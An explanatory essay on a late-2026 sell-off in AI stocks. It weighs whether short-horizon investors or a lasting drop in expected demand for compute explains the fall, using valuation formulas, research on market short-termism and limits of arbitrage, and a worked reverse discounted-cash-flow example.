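# Judging whether a fall in AI stocks reflects short-term investors or a lasting change in demand for computing

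## What falls in a correction, and what the two explanations claim

In autumn 2026, shares in the companies that build and sell artificial intelligence fell far enough to pull the S&P 500, the standard index of large American companies, more than 10% below its October record. Some people who follow these companies blamed investors who look only a quarter or two ahead. Others thought investors had realised that the world will need less compute (the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that trains and runs AI models) than they had assumed. The difference matters to an electricity company planning new lines, or a firm about to sign a ten-year lease on a data centre, because it can mostly ignore short-term selling but not a lasting drop in demand for compute.

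### Corrections and bear markets

A correction is a drop of at least 10% in a share index from its recent peak, and a bear market is a drop of at least 20%. ABC News' *A 10% drop for the stock market is unnerving* (2026) gives these as Wall Street's usual definitions, and notes that corrections have come regularly for more than a century and that professionals often regard them as healthy. These conventional thresholds measure only the size of the drop, so a drop that follows a war gets the same name as one of the same size that follows a rise in interest rates.

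Whether a fall is called a correction or a bear market also depends on the index. On 20 November 2026 the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, both closed in correction, while the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 briefly crossed into a bear market, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026). Chip companies had already fallen much further, with the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index almost 39% below its high at the worst point, according to Wong's *Tech and AI are under pressure* (2026). That high came in June, four months before the S&P 500 peaked, so the date when AI stocks started falling depends on the index too.

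The S&P 500 weights companies by market value (share price times number of shares), so a few very large AI companies can move the whole index. The Associated Press's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026) attributes both the year's gains and the November slide to them. If AI companies make up 35% of an index and fall 30% while every other share price stays the same, the index falls 10.5%, and the stock market is said to be in correction.

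### Where the money goes

The 35% in that example is realistic. At the end of 2025, the largest listed AI companies made up 30–40% of stock-market value in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, according to *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks. The bulletin divides the industry into five layers: compute, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications.

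People pay for chatbot subscriptions, and companies pay for models according to how much they use them. The money goes either directly to a model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or to an application company that then pays a model developer. Model developers need enormous amounts of compute to train models and run them for users, and they rent much of it from cloud companies. The largest of these, the hyperscalers, include Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet (Google's parent). Smaller ones called neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, buy AI chips, often with borrowed money, and rent them out. Cloud companies spend the rent, and a good deal more, on data centres and on chips from designers such as Nvidia and AMD. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea supply the memory, and ASML in the Netherlands builds machines for the chip factories.

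In practice, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon work in most or all of the five layers and are often their own customers. Chip makers and hyperscalers also buy stakes in model developers and neoclouds, which in turn commit to buying chips or computing power from them for years. BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), the opening chapter of its annual economic report, calls this circular financing. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that this financing makes the underlying demand hard to gauge. A chip sale is weaker evidence of what end users want when the seller helped to pay for it.

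There is no official list of AI stocks. The 20 companies that Frost and colleagues chose include Apple and Tesla, and the bulletin counts each company's whole value, phones and cars included. It leaves out CoreWeave and the smaller data-centre operators, which the press counts as AI stocks. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN each fell more than 14% in a single day in early November. OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded when the bulletin came out in February (Anthropic listed in November). Shares in chip and memory makers, hyperscalers and neoclouds are the most informative for judging compute demand, because these companies' income depends most directly on how much compute the world buys.

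### What a share is worth

Someone who buys a share buys a claim on the cash that the company will have left over for its owners in future. Cash that arrives later is worth less today, partly because money in hand can earn interest in the meantime and partly because the later cash may never come. Investors therefore mark down each future year's amount by a yearly percentage, the discount rate, which combines an interest rate with a premium for risk. The value of the share is the sum of the marked-down amounts:

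V = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here Cₜ is the cash per share that investors expect in year t, and r is the discount rate. That cash is worth Cₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ today.

At a discount rate of 8%, $100 due in ten years is worth $46.32 now. At 9% it is worth $42.24, about 9% less. The same change in the rate lowers the value of $100 due next year by less than 1%. AI shares are very sensitive to the discount rate because most of their value comes from cash expected many years from now. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) cites an ECB analysis showing that free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) turned negative this year at most American hyperscalers.

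Suppose instead that the rate stays at 8% and investors cut their forecast for year ten from $100 to $91.20. The value is again $42.24, so you can't tell from the size of a drop whether the forecasts or the discount rate changed. Prices can also move away from value when buyers are too optimistic or sellers have to raise cash quickly.

### The two explanations

Explanation A, short horizons, is that investors who look only a quarter or two ahead sold AI shares and pushed prices down, while informed people still expect the same compute use five or more years out.

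Explanation B, a lasting fall in demand: the expected long-run path of compute use has moved down, and the move will last.

Five years is far enough out that one weak quarter or one delayed building makes little difference to the forecast.

Explanation A would be wrong if the sellers were patient holders who redid the sum in the formula and got a lower answer. It would also be wrong if the sellers were as impatient as it requires but long-range forecasts of compute use fell in the same weeks. Wong comes close to arguing for explanation A in full, claiming that sentiment worsened faster than demand for computing capacity and that delays to single projects don't show that the long investment cycle has broken down. In support, Wong cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres' electricity consumption will nearly double between 2025 and 2030. This is the right kind of evidence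 because it covers the years ahead, but only forecasts made after the fall can show that expectations did not change.

Dan Ives, a technology analyst quoted by ABC News, called the selling panic-driven, and the bank BNP Paribas saw "panic selling", according to *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But panic is different from a short investment horizon. Wong also mentions hedge funds cutting their borrowing, and a fund that has to repay its lenders sells regardless of what it thinks about 2032. Showing that the sellers trade often doesn't establish that short-term thinking caused the fall either, because someone who plans to keep a share for three months still needs a buyer at the end, and that buyer may care about cash ten years away.

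Explanation B fails if long-run forecasts never moved, or if they dipped and then recovered. It can hold even if compute use keeps growing. Suppose forecasters expected use to grow by 40% a year for five years and now expect 30% (both rates are invented). Use would still reach 3.7 times today's level, but that is 31% less than the 5.4 times previously forecast, and companies that built for the old forecast would be in trouble. CNA's *Why are AI stocks tumbling when demand is still booming?* (2026) posed its question in October, when chipmakers were reporting record profits as their shares fell. Booming demand today is compatible with both explanations.

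Explanation B concerns how much compute customers want to run at a given price. Limits on construction would instead reduce compute use by restricting supply. Reuters reports a UBS estimate that building pauses could put at risk around 30% of the data-centre capacity that the United States expects to add in 2028. If that happened, customers would run less compute than they wanted, and the hourly price of renting an AI chip would probably rise, whereas a fall in demand would push it down. More efficient AI models are a better candidate for explanation B, and Croucher raises the possibility that models will need less compute than people thought. But less compute per task need not mean less compute overall, since cheaper tasks attract more users.

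Read strictly, the two explanations contradict each other, because long-run expectations stay the same in explanation A and change in explanation B. But each can account for part of a price fall. In a 30% drop, lower forecasts might account for ten percentage points and hurried selling for the other twenty. Both explanations can also be wrong. If patient investors sold because they mistakenly cut their long-run forecasts, explanation A fails because the sellers were patient, and explanation B fails because demand for computing never falls to the path they forecast.

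### Other causes of the same fall

Many falls need neither explanation.

| What changed | Effect in the formula | Expected compute use in five or more years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short-horizon investors sold (A) | None; the price drops below V | Unchanged |
| Long-run demand for compute fell (B) | Later C terms fall | Lower, and stays lower |
| Interest rates rose | r rises | Unchanged, at least at first |
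| Investors want more reward for risk | r rises | Unchanged |
| Trouble at one firm | That firm's C terms fall | Usually unchanged |
| Lenders became stricter | r rises and C terms fall for firms that borrow | Lower if the squeeze lasts |
| Prices were too high before | None; the price drops back towards V | Unchanged |

Interest rates are the clearest example. In November 2026 ten-year US government bonds yielded close to 5%, Croucher notes, and according to ABC News investors expected the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, to raise its own rate in December. Higher rates alone would hurt AI shares more than shares in a grocery chain, which earns its cash sooner, even if nobody changed their mind about demand for computing. The extra return investors expect for taking risk can also change separately from interest rates. BIS found that this premium had shrunk markedly for the largest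 American shares since the pandemic, so a return to its old level would lower prices.

Nvidia's shares lost 23% in a week after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, left (the board has since reinstated him). Croucher says trouble at Nvidia is too small a cause for a market-wide fall, which is probably right about the fall as a whole. But Nvidia can affect other AI stocks more than most companies can, because it has a large weight in the indexes and, as ABC News points out, has supplied cash to companies across the industry. An investor who doubts Nvidia therefore has some reason to doubt its customers.

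Credit problems are harder to assign to one explanation. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, expected AI companies to move from paying for investment out of operating cash to borrowing for it. Once they borrow, their investment depends partly on lenders' confidence. Reuters reported that the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default was at a record high on 5 November. A brief credit squeeze delays some buildings, but a long one leaves model developers unable to pay for as much compute as they had planned to rent, at which point the credit problem fits explanation B.

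Prices may also have been too high beforehand. BIS found that share prices for the largest companies implied earnings growth well above what such companies had historically achieved. David Trainer, who runs the research firm New Constructs, told ABC News that "the bubble is popping" and blamed over-investment. His claim is about spending relative to returns, and it could be true even if compute use exactly matched forecasts, so it differs from explanation B. *The AI investment race*, a 2026 BIS working paper, models companies that race to commit money early and puts their investment at around 1.5 times the efficient level, or around three times where demand is less elastic (where a lower price brings in fewer extra purchases). Companies in such a race can overspend even when people want the product. Croucher describes telecom companies doing roughly this in the late 1990s, with demand eventually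 catching up with their networks after many of the builders had gone bankrupt.

### Compute use, chip orders, capital spending and profits

People who say that AI demand is strong or weakening may mean any of four quantities. Compute use is the computing work that customers run and pay for. Chip orders are purchases of new chips. Capital spending is money that companies put into long-lived assets, including chips, buildings and electrical equipment. Profits are what AI firms have left after their costs.

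Use can grow while orders fall, because a cloud company that bought two years' worth of chips in one year can serve rising use for a while without ordering more. Orders can also grow faster than use. BIS observes that shortages tempt firms to lock in future capacity through long contracts. Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier, therefore measures what its customers decided to buy, and only indirectly how much anyone uses the chips.

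Capital spending can rise simply because land, power equipment or memory costs more. When it falls, AI stocks need not move together, because Nvidia loses sales while the hyperscaler that stopped buying has more free cash flow. Croucher reports that Richard Saperstein, chief investment officer at Treasury Partners, argued that slower spending could free up cash at the hyperscalers and make the cycle last longer.

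Profits can be the measure least related to how much computing is used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares, reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year alongside a loss of about $80 billion. The loss arose because Anthropic's rising share price forced it to revalue notes it had issued, and is unrelated to how much computing anyone did. Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that these commitments bind Anthropic while its customers can leave at any time. If many of them left, compute use would drop at once, and so would Anthropic's profits, but its cloud suppliers would keep reporting healthy revenue for as long as Anthropic could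 pay.

AI shares fell again on 4 December, with Nvidia down more than 7%. EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026) attributed the fall to doubts about whether AI sales can cover the industry's infrastructure costs. These doubts concern profits and could prove justified even if compute use grows as forecast. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026), summarising the ECB's review, mentions one way this could happen, in which cheaper AI models take business from expensive ones and customers run as much as before for less money.

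## Do investors price AI firms on the next quarter or two?

Explanation A, in which short-horizon investors push AI shares down while long-run demand for compute stays the same, rests on an argument that has come up in one AI sell-off after another. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The people who set the prices of AI shares look one or two quarters ahead.
2. Demand for compute develops over many years.
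3. So a fall in those prices is poor evidence about long-run demand for compute.

Hardly anyone disputes that demand for computing takes years to develop. People disagree about whether investors price AI firms on only the next quarter or two. Even if investors do, a fall in AI stocks might still reflect a lasting change in that demand.

Nvidia fell 3.9% and AMD 7.9% during a day's trading in April 2026 on reports that OpenAI had missed some of its internal targets. Duprey, in *Semiconductor Stocks Tumble on OpenAI Warning*, wrote that investors were behaving as though AI demand had to grow "in a straight line every quarter". Duprey relied on Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business, who expected demand to exceed supply for years. Kurian is well informed, but he has an interest in that forecast because he sells the capacity. In August, Mike Wilson, Morgan Stanley's chief US equity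 strategist, made a milder version of the case, expecting the "AI infrastructure story" to survive that summer's selling, according to Subhani (2026) in *Tech stock sell-off tests AI hype*.

Duprey also conceded that chip shares were coming down from a price that only perfection could justify, and Wilson that the market had stopped rewarding AI investment "on faith alone". If so, shares fell because the earlier price was too high, not because investors were impatient.

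The argument was already familiar in August 2024, when Nvidia's shares had fallen 25% in under two months. Advisor Perspectives carried a Bloomberg News report in which the fund manager Ken Mahoney said that "nothing has changed fundamentally". Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, which supplied more than 40% of Nvidia's revenue, had said they would keep investing. Nvidia's later revenue shows that Mahoney was right about demand, but it doesn't explain why people sold. The same report mentioned fears about the American economy and the unwinding of carry trades (bets that investors fund by borrowing where interest rates are low), and Mahoney added that the companies had probably got a little ahead of themselves.

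### Holding a share briefly and pricing it for the long run

People often cite how quickly shares change hands as evidence that investors price them on the short term. On the New York Stock Exchange, yearly turnover of the average share was 12% in 1960, 73% in 1987 and 52% in 1989, according to Froot, Perold and Stein in *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons*. They estimate that the average holding period fell from roughly ten years to two. But the pricing horizon, which is how far ahead the cash flows built into a share's price extend, can be much longer than the holding period.

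An investor who plans to sell a share in three months still has good reason to care about what the company will pay in year ten, because the resale price depends on it. In the earlier discounting example, $100 paid in ten years is worth $46.32 today at 8%. If that $100 is a share's only payment over the next ten years, someone who buys the share and sells it after three months gets no cash from the company, only the resale price. By then the payment is nine and three-quarter years away, so the next buyer will pay $47.22, and the first buyer earns 8% a year. But if investors cut their year-ten forecast to $91.20 during those three months, the resale price drops to $43.06 and the first buyer loses 7%.

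In symbols, a buyer who plans to sell after a year will pay

P₀ = (C₁ + P₁)/(1 + r)

where C₁ is the year's cash and P₁ the expected resale price. The next buyer works out P₁ the same way, from C₂ and P₂. Substitute repeatedly, assume that nobody expects the price to grow faster than the discount rate for ever, and the sum of all future cash comes back, although no owner kept the share for more than a year.

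Froot and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer that announces it will spend $100 million on modernising a plant. The savings start only after two years but are worth $300 million today. If investors understand the project, the company's value should rise by $200 million on the day of the announcement, and a trader who sells that afternoon gets the gain. They also checked whether faster trading had made prices less stable. Moves of more than 10% in a month happened seven times in the 1970s and three times in the 1980s, when turnover was far higher. Germany and Switzerland had turnover above 100% a year and below-average volatility. Their data stop in 1990, and steady prices could still be wrong, so this is limited evidence against one kind of harm from fast trading.

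The argument is weakest in assuming that investors understand the project. If shareholders see only that earnings have fallen by $100 million, they may reasonably suspect that the business is deteriorating and value the shares lower. Froot and colleagues call this an information gap. It makes the share price fall in response to long-term spending even when every shareholder is trying to think about the long term.

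### How a chain of buyers can drift from value

The substitution above also assumes that today's buyers can predict what later buyers will think. *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* (Allen, Morris and Shin, 2006) analyzes markets where investors know different things and each must soon sell to the next.

Suppose the published view is that a chip company's share is worth $100, while its true worth is $60. Each investor has also done private research, which is right on average and as reliable as the published view. Investors who weigh the two equally will think the share is worth $80 on average, and the price would be about that if they could all hold it until the true value comes out. An investor who must resell before then has to guess what the next buyers will believe. Those buyers have all read the published view but haven't seen this investor's research, so the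 investor gives the published view extra weight. With one resale before the true value comes out, the price is $90, and with two it is $95. The share then trades well above what its typical owner thinks it is worth, even though every investor has reasoned correctly.

Unlike in this simple version, traders in the full model of Allen and colleagues learn from past prices. They also dislike risk and face random changes in supply. Prices still differ on average from the consensus estimate of value, and they respond to a change in value more slowly than the consensus does.

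So the chain can fail, but that doesn't obviously support explanation A. If private opinion about compute demand has worsened while published opinion stays optimistic, the price stays too high for a while and then drops. That drop reflects late news about long-run demand, which supports explanation B. In the model, the price is too low only when published opinion is more pessimistic than private research. This might be true of the widely read reports of OpenAI's missed targets, if cloud companies' customers knew that demand was stronger than the reports suggested.

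*Herd on the Street* (Froot, Scharfstein and Stein, 1992) describes a related problem. A trader who will sell in three months profits from research only if other traders learn the same thing and act on it before then. That trader earns nothing from correctly estimating how much electricity data centres will use in 2032, but can earn a lot from correctly guessing next month's Nvidia results. Traders therefore crowd into the same near-term facts and leave long-run research undone. Of the theoretical arguments, this is probably the best support for the claim that prices reflect only the next quarter or two. But it implies that prices contain little information about the distant future, which can leave them too high as easily as too low.

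### Why better-informed investors may not step in

An investor who studies AI firms' prospects in 2032 could buy what short-sighted investors sell, and wait. This is a form of arbitrage, which means buying what is underpriced and selling what is overpriced. If enough money did this, short-sighted selling would barely move prices. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) showed why arbitrage can fail just when prices are furthest from value. The few specialists who can spot a wrong price mostly invest other people's money.

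Their model has three periods, illustrated here with invented figures. A block of shares is worth $100, which everyone will learn in the third period. In the first period, nervous investors put only $70 into the shares. Specialist funds, which know the true value, invest all $20 they have, so the price is $90. In the second period, the nervous investors become more nervous and put in only $60. If the funds still had $20 to invest, the price would be $80. But the funds' shares have lost value, and their clients see the loss without being able to judge the strategy behind it. Suppose clients withdraw a dollar for every dollar lost. The price then falls to $72, because the funds' $20 is now worth $16, clients withdraw $4, and only $12 is left to support the shares.

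Anyone who bought at $72 would make 39% by the third period, but the funds that know this have less money than when they started. Clients reasonably use past returns as a guide because they can't tell an unlucky fund from an incompetent one. Funds that foresee this may hold back some cash at the start, so they do less to limit the first fall.

Shleifer and Vishny assumed that a share's true value is certain to be revealed in period three, but nobody is certain what Nvidia is worth. For simplicity, they also considered only excessive pessimism. A fund that bets against an overpriced share faces the same trouble with its clients when the price keeps rising, so limits to arbitrage could have kept AI shares too high before a fall as well as too low after it.

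According to *Payoff Complementarities and Financial Fragility*, a study of mutual funds, poor performance led to larger withdrawals from funds whose assets were hard to sell quickly. Investors in those funds have a reason to leave early, because those who stay bear the cost of the hurried sales. The pattern disappeared in funds with mostly large investors. Nvidia and Microsoft shares are among the easiest in the world to sell, so this kind of run is more likely to explain falls in the shares of small data-centre operators than in those of the largest companies.

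### Short-sighted managers and short-sighted prices

Much of the research cited on short-termism is about company managers. In Stein's 1989 model, *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, high earnings today are a sign of high earnings later, so managers who care about the current share price have a motive to inflate today's earnings in ways outsiders can't see, for instance by cutting back on customer service or by raising prices and losing market share. Investors expect this and discount the reported earnings accordingly, so managers fool nobody. Managers still do it because investors would assume some inflation even if a manager stopped, and would mistake honest figures for poor ones.

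Managers keep going until the last dollar they add to today's profit takes c′ dollars off next year's, where

c′ = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

Here π is the fraction of their stock that managers expect to sell soon, and α is how much investors raise their forecast of each later year's earnings when today's earnings are a dollar higher. If r is 8%, π is 10% and α is 0.2 (invented values), c′ is $1.50. These managers will give up $1.50 next year to report an extra $1 now, and will turn down any investment hidden from investors that returns less than 50%. If π were zero, c′ would be $1.08, which reflects only the normal 8% return.

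The share price in this model is correct throughout. Stein's managers are short-sighted and the investors are not, so the model can't support the claim that investors price AI firms on the next two quarters. It also predicts that companies will cut the spending that outsiders can't see, and leave factories and equipment mostly alone. AI data centres are about as visible as corporate spending gets, and the hyperscalers have been building them at the expense of free cash flow. (The cost also reaches reported profit only gradually, as depreciation, which makes the spending easier on managers who watch quarterly earnings.)

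For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. Most would avoid starting a worthwhile project if it meant missing the profit that analysts expected for the current quarter. The 2004 version of the study reported that 78% would give up economic value to keep earnings smooth, and that firms did so because the market severely punishes missed targets. According to *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, the researchers had expected to find executives adjusting the accounts and were surprised when executives admitted to changing real business decisions.

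Companies' investment decisions support the same conclusion. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist compared listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries. The listed companies invested less and responded less to new opportunities, and the gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news.

A sharp fall in a firm's share price after a missed target may be a sensible response to what the miss reveals about later years, particularly if investors know that managers will do nearly anything to avoid a miss. Executives who fear that reaction will cut investment, even when share prices depend on cash the firm will earn ten years from now. So neither the fall nor the cuts show how far ahead investors look.

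### Do share prices undervalue distant cash?

*The Short Long* (Haldane and Davies, 2011) used the share prices of 624 British and American companies to test whether investors mark down future cash by more than interest rates and risk can justify. Its measure, x, multiplies the value of future cash once for each year of waiting. If x is 1, investors apply no extra discount. If x is 0.95, cash one year away loses an extra 5% of its value, and a $10 payment five years away, worth $6.65 after adjusting for interest rates and risk, is valued at only $5.14.

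To estimate x, they needed investors' expectations of future dividends and share prices, which nobody records. They predicted these expectations from earlier share prices, dividends and earnings, estimated each company's risk premium from its debt and how strongly its shares move with the market, and then found the x that best fitted the actual share prices.

| Years | x, all companies | x, IT companies |
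| --- | --- | --- |
| 1985–1994 | 1.001 | 0.957 (not significantly below 1) |
| 1995–2004 | 0.938 | 0.892 |
| 1985–2004 | 0.937 | 0.902 |

Taken literally, the IT figure for the second decade means investors valued cash due in ten years at about a third of what it was worth. Haldane and Davies concluded that excess discounting runs at 5–10% a year and is increasing. Their 2014 follow-up with two colleagues also found that investors' horizons were shortening, according to *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented*, a review of the debate.

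The estimate of x depends on how the years are combined. The 20 separate yearly estimates average 0.9935, which implies almost no short-sightedness, while pooling the same years gives 0.937. A low x is also hard to tell apart from a risk premium that the model has underestimated. At the average riskless rate in the sample, 8.5%, an x of 0.938 has the same effect as raising that rate to 15.7%, so investors who wanted more reward for risk than the model allowed would look short-sighted. *Are financial markets 'short-termist'?*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market British think tank, objects that the test assumes savers want the same interest rate over every period. That is only partly fair, because Haldane and Davies let the riskless rate vary with the length of the wait. But they held each company's risk premium constant, so if investors want a larger premium for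 distant cash, the test would count that as short-sightedness too.

A constant tendency to undervalue distant cash can't explain a sudden fall, because investors with that tendency would pay too little for AI shares both before and after it. Short-term investors can explain the fall only if they abruptly became more impatient, or if bad near-term news hit prices that already depended too heavily on the near term.

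Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that American companies are too focused on the short term. Critics have accused them of this for decades, and Kaplan argues that the damage should have shown up in profits by now, but profits have stayed high. His 2017 paper, *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented*, adds that price-earnings ratios (share price divided by yearly profit per share) were at historic highs and that research and development spending had reached a record, which would be surprising if companies thought only about the quarter. This is good evidence against a large and growing short-term bias across the whole market, but impatient sellers could still dominate one group of shares for a fortnight.

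The prices of young technology companies are even harder to explain if investors look only two quarters ahead. Investors have long placed high values on start-ups that lose money, and Stein repeats a joke among the analysts who cover them: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Nvidia traded at about 44 times its expected yearly profit in June 2024, so two quarters' profit equaled little more than 1% of the price.

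### Overreaction to news about the long run

Even if investors do think about the distant future, they may misjudge it. *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2024) combines analysts' forecasts of how fast profits at S&P 500 companies would grow over the next three to five years into a monthly index going back to 1981, and compares it with later share returns.

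When analysts' long-term forecasts were high, returns over the next five years were low. An index of these forecasts accounted for 25% of the variation in five-year returns, while forecasts for the coming year accounted for 3%. Bordalo and colleagues attribute this to overreaction. After a run of good profits, analysts raise their long-term forecasts too far, share prices rise with them, and profits then disappoint. A rise in the index over a year predicted both the disappointing profits and the low returns. The index still had predictive power after they allowed for how expensive shares already were, so it is unlikely that analysts were just inferring their forecasts from share prices.

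The pattern also appears among individual companies. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues found in *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* that the shares with the most optimistic long-term forecasts earned much less than those with the most pessimistic. *Long Term Expectations and Aggregate Fluctuations*, also by Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, found that in the wider economy, optimism about long-term profits came with an investment boom, followed one to two years later by disappointing profits and weaker activity.

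If the same is true of AI shares, the price before a fall was too high because investors looked years ahead and expected too much, and the fall corrected it. The error can also run the other way. In the 2008 financial crisis, long-term forecasts and share prices both fell sharply and high returns followed, which suggests that investors had become too pessimistic about the long run. A fall in AI shares could also reflect excessive pessimism.

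Analysts' forecasts are only a stand-in for what investors believe, and 34 years of data contain only about seven separate five-year periods, so the dot-com boom and the 2008 crisis probably drive much of the result. The results are also hard to reconcile with Haldane and Davies's test, in which investors undervalued IT companies' future cash flows most severely in the decade that includes the dot-com bubble. Both could be partly right if investors undervalue distant cash flows on average but exaggerate changes in them. The work on overreaction is more useful for judging a sudden fall, because it tracks how expectations change.

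The evidence on AI shares in 2026 comes from single episodes. In July the Chinese memory maker CXMT listed in Shanghai, and shares in its rivals SK Hynix and Micron fell. CXMT doesn't yet produce, on a commercial scale, the high-bandwidth memory that AI data centres need, and Subhani expects the memory chip shortage to last until at least 2030. An investor looking two quarters ahead would have had little reason to sell. Subhani calls the selling a bit of an overreaction, which fits Bordalo and colleagues' account.

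Microsoft's shares also rose that summer when it reported strong results and said it would extend the useful life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years. This is weak evidence that investors are patient, because the change would have pleased those with a very short horizon too. Longer-lived data centres could bring in more cash in the 2040s, but spreading a building's cost over more years also reduces the depreciation charged against this quarter's profit.

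### From short-sighted prices to unchanged demand

Even if AI shares trade on the next quarter or two, a fall isn't necessarily poor evidence about long-run demand, because the next quarter's results are also evidence about later years. The strength of that evidence depends on how much of any surprise in those results is likely to last.

In Stein's model, earnings are the sum of a lasting part, whose random changes persist, and a passing part, which is gone by the next period. If changes in the lasting part have the same variance as the passing part, a rational forecaster who sees earnings fall a dollar short of the forecast should cut the forecast for every later period by 62 cents. If their variance is only a tenth as large, the cut should be 27 cents. Nobody knows the ratio for AI companies, but it is unlikely to be tiny in an industry that is young and changes fast. A large drop in price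 after one weak quarter could therefore be the right response from an investor with a very long horizon.

The argument also applies to rising prices. If impatient traders set the price in November, they presumably also set it in June, in which case the record highs were no better evidence of strong demand than the fall is of weak demand. Someone who cited the boom as proof that the world needs more data centres can't then dismiss the slump by blaming impatient traders.

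If stock prices are uninformative about long-run demand for computing, a fall doesn't show whether that demand has weakened. People who argue that investors focus on the next quarter or two tend to conclude that demand hasn't weakened, but that claim needs its own evidence, such as the rental prices and usage that cloud companies report.

### Signs of forced or short-horizon selling

A price chart doesn't show why people sold, but some kinds of selling leave evidence. Forced selling differs from short-sighted selling, but neither suggests that demand for computing has changed, because neither kind of seller has revised their forecast of it.

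A fund that must raise cash sells whatever it can sell quickly, so its other holdings fall at the same time, including ones unrelated to computing. If airlines that the same hedge funds own fall along with Nvidia while airlines they don't own hold up, the funds' need for cash explains more of the fall than any view about chips does. This comparison is slow to make because large American fund managers have to publish their holdings only once a quarter, up to 45 days after it ends. Banks that lend to hedge funds see the selling sooner and sometimes describe it to the press.

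Withdrawals by clients are easier to follow. If money left technology funds before the shares fell, the withdrawals may have helped cause the fall. If it left afterwards, clients were reacting to losses, as Shleifer and Vishny describe, and the withdrawals can explain why the fall got worse but not why it began. Withdrawals from funds that track the whole S&P 500 can't explain why AI shares fell more than the rest, because such a fund sells some of every stock it holds, in proportion, when clients leave.

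The most direct sign of short-term pricing is a price that recovers without any news that would change forecasts. For example, the market crashed in October 1989, but the Dow fell only 2.5% over the month, from 2,714 at the start to 2,646 on 1 November, so an investor who checked monthly would barely have noticed. AI shares seldom recover without such news. Technology shares had rebounded by 11 August 2026 from the selling of late July, but Amazon and Microsoft had published strong results in between, which gave buyers a reason to change their minds.

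A price recovery alone can't show whether short-sighted selling or overreaction caused the fall, because shares also recovered after 2008, when long-term forecasts had fallen along with prices. Forecasts for three to five years ahead can help distinguish the two. If they held steady while prices fell and the price then came back, impatient or forced sellers are the likely cause. If they dropped and then recovered, investors were looking far ahead and got it wrong. Analysts are often slow to cut their numbers, so steady forecasts in the first week or two are weak evidence of short-sighted selling.

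Waiting for a reversal is difficult mainly because nobody knows how long it should take. Funds that lost clients need time to attract new money, and the returns that Bordalo and colleagues predict arrive over as much as five years. A company that has to sign a data-centre lease next month will have the withdrawal figures and revised forecasts by then, but it will almost certainly have to decide before it knows whether the price recovers.

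## Working out what a price fall implies

Someone who has to decide before the withdrawal figures and revised forecasts arrive can still learn something from the fall itself. The valuation formula normally turns forecasts into a price, but an analyst can also put in the new price and solve for the growth or discount rate that would make it correct. Analysts call this method a reverse discounted cash flow, and its result implied expectations. It shows how much expectations would have to change to justify the fall, though not what the sellers were thinking.

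### An invented firm

Suppose a firm will have $100 million of cash left for its owners next year. The cash grows 20% a year until it reaches $516 million in year 10, then 4% a year forever. Investors use a discount rate of 10%.

The first ten years' cash is worth $1,387 million today. A stream of payments that grows at a constant rate forever is worth the next payment divided by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. Everything after year 10 is therefore worth 516 × 1.04/(0.10 − 0.04), or about $8,944 million, at the end of year 10, which is $3,448 million today. The firm is worth $4,835 million in total, and 71% of that comes from cash more than ten years away.

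| What changes, with all else the same | Value ($ million) | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half of next year's cash never arrives | 4,790 | 1% |
| The whole path starts one year later | 4,396 | 9% |
| The discount rate is 11% | 4,012 | 17% |
| No cash for ten years, then the original path | 3,448 | 29% |
| Fast growth ends after year 5 | 2,777 | 43% |

Losing two quarters of cash, or half of next year's total, would lower the firm's value by about 1%. Even if the firm paid its owners nothing for ten years and then made the payments originally expected from year 11 on, it would lose less than 30% of its value. So bad news about two quarters can't by itself justify a 30% fall. Either investors lowered their long-run forecasts, or they raised the discount rate, or the price was wrong before or after the fall.

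The size of a price fall doesn't show what caused it. A 30% fall takes the firm's value to $3,385 million, which a discount rate of 12% would explain. So would growth of 14.6% a year up to year 10, which would leave that year's cash flow about a third lower, or a delay of nearly four years in all the firm's cash flows. Similarly, losing five years of fast growth would cut the firm's value by 43%, but so would a discount rate 3.4 points higher.

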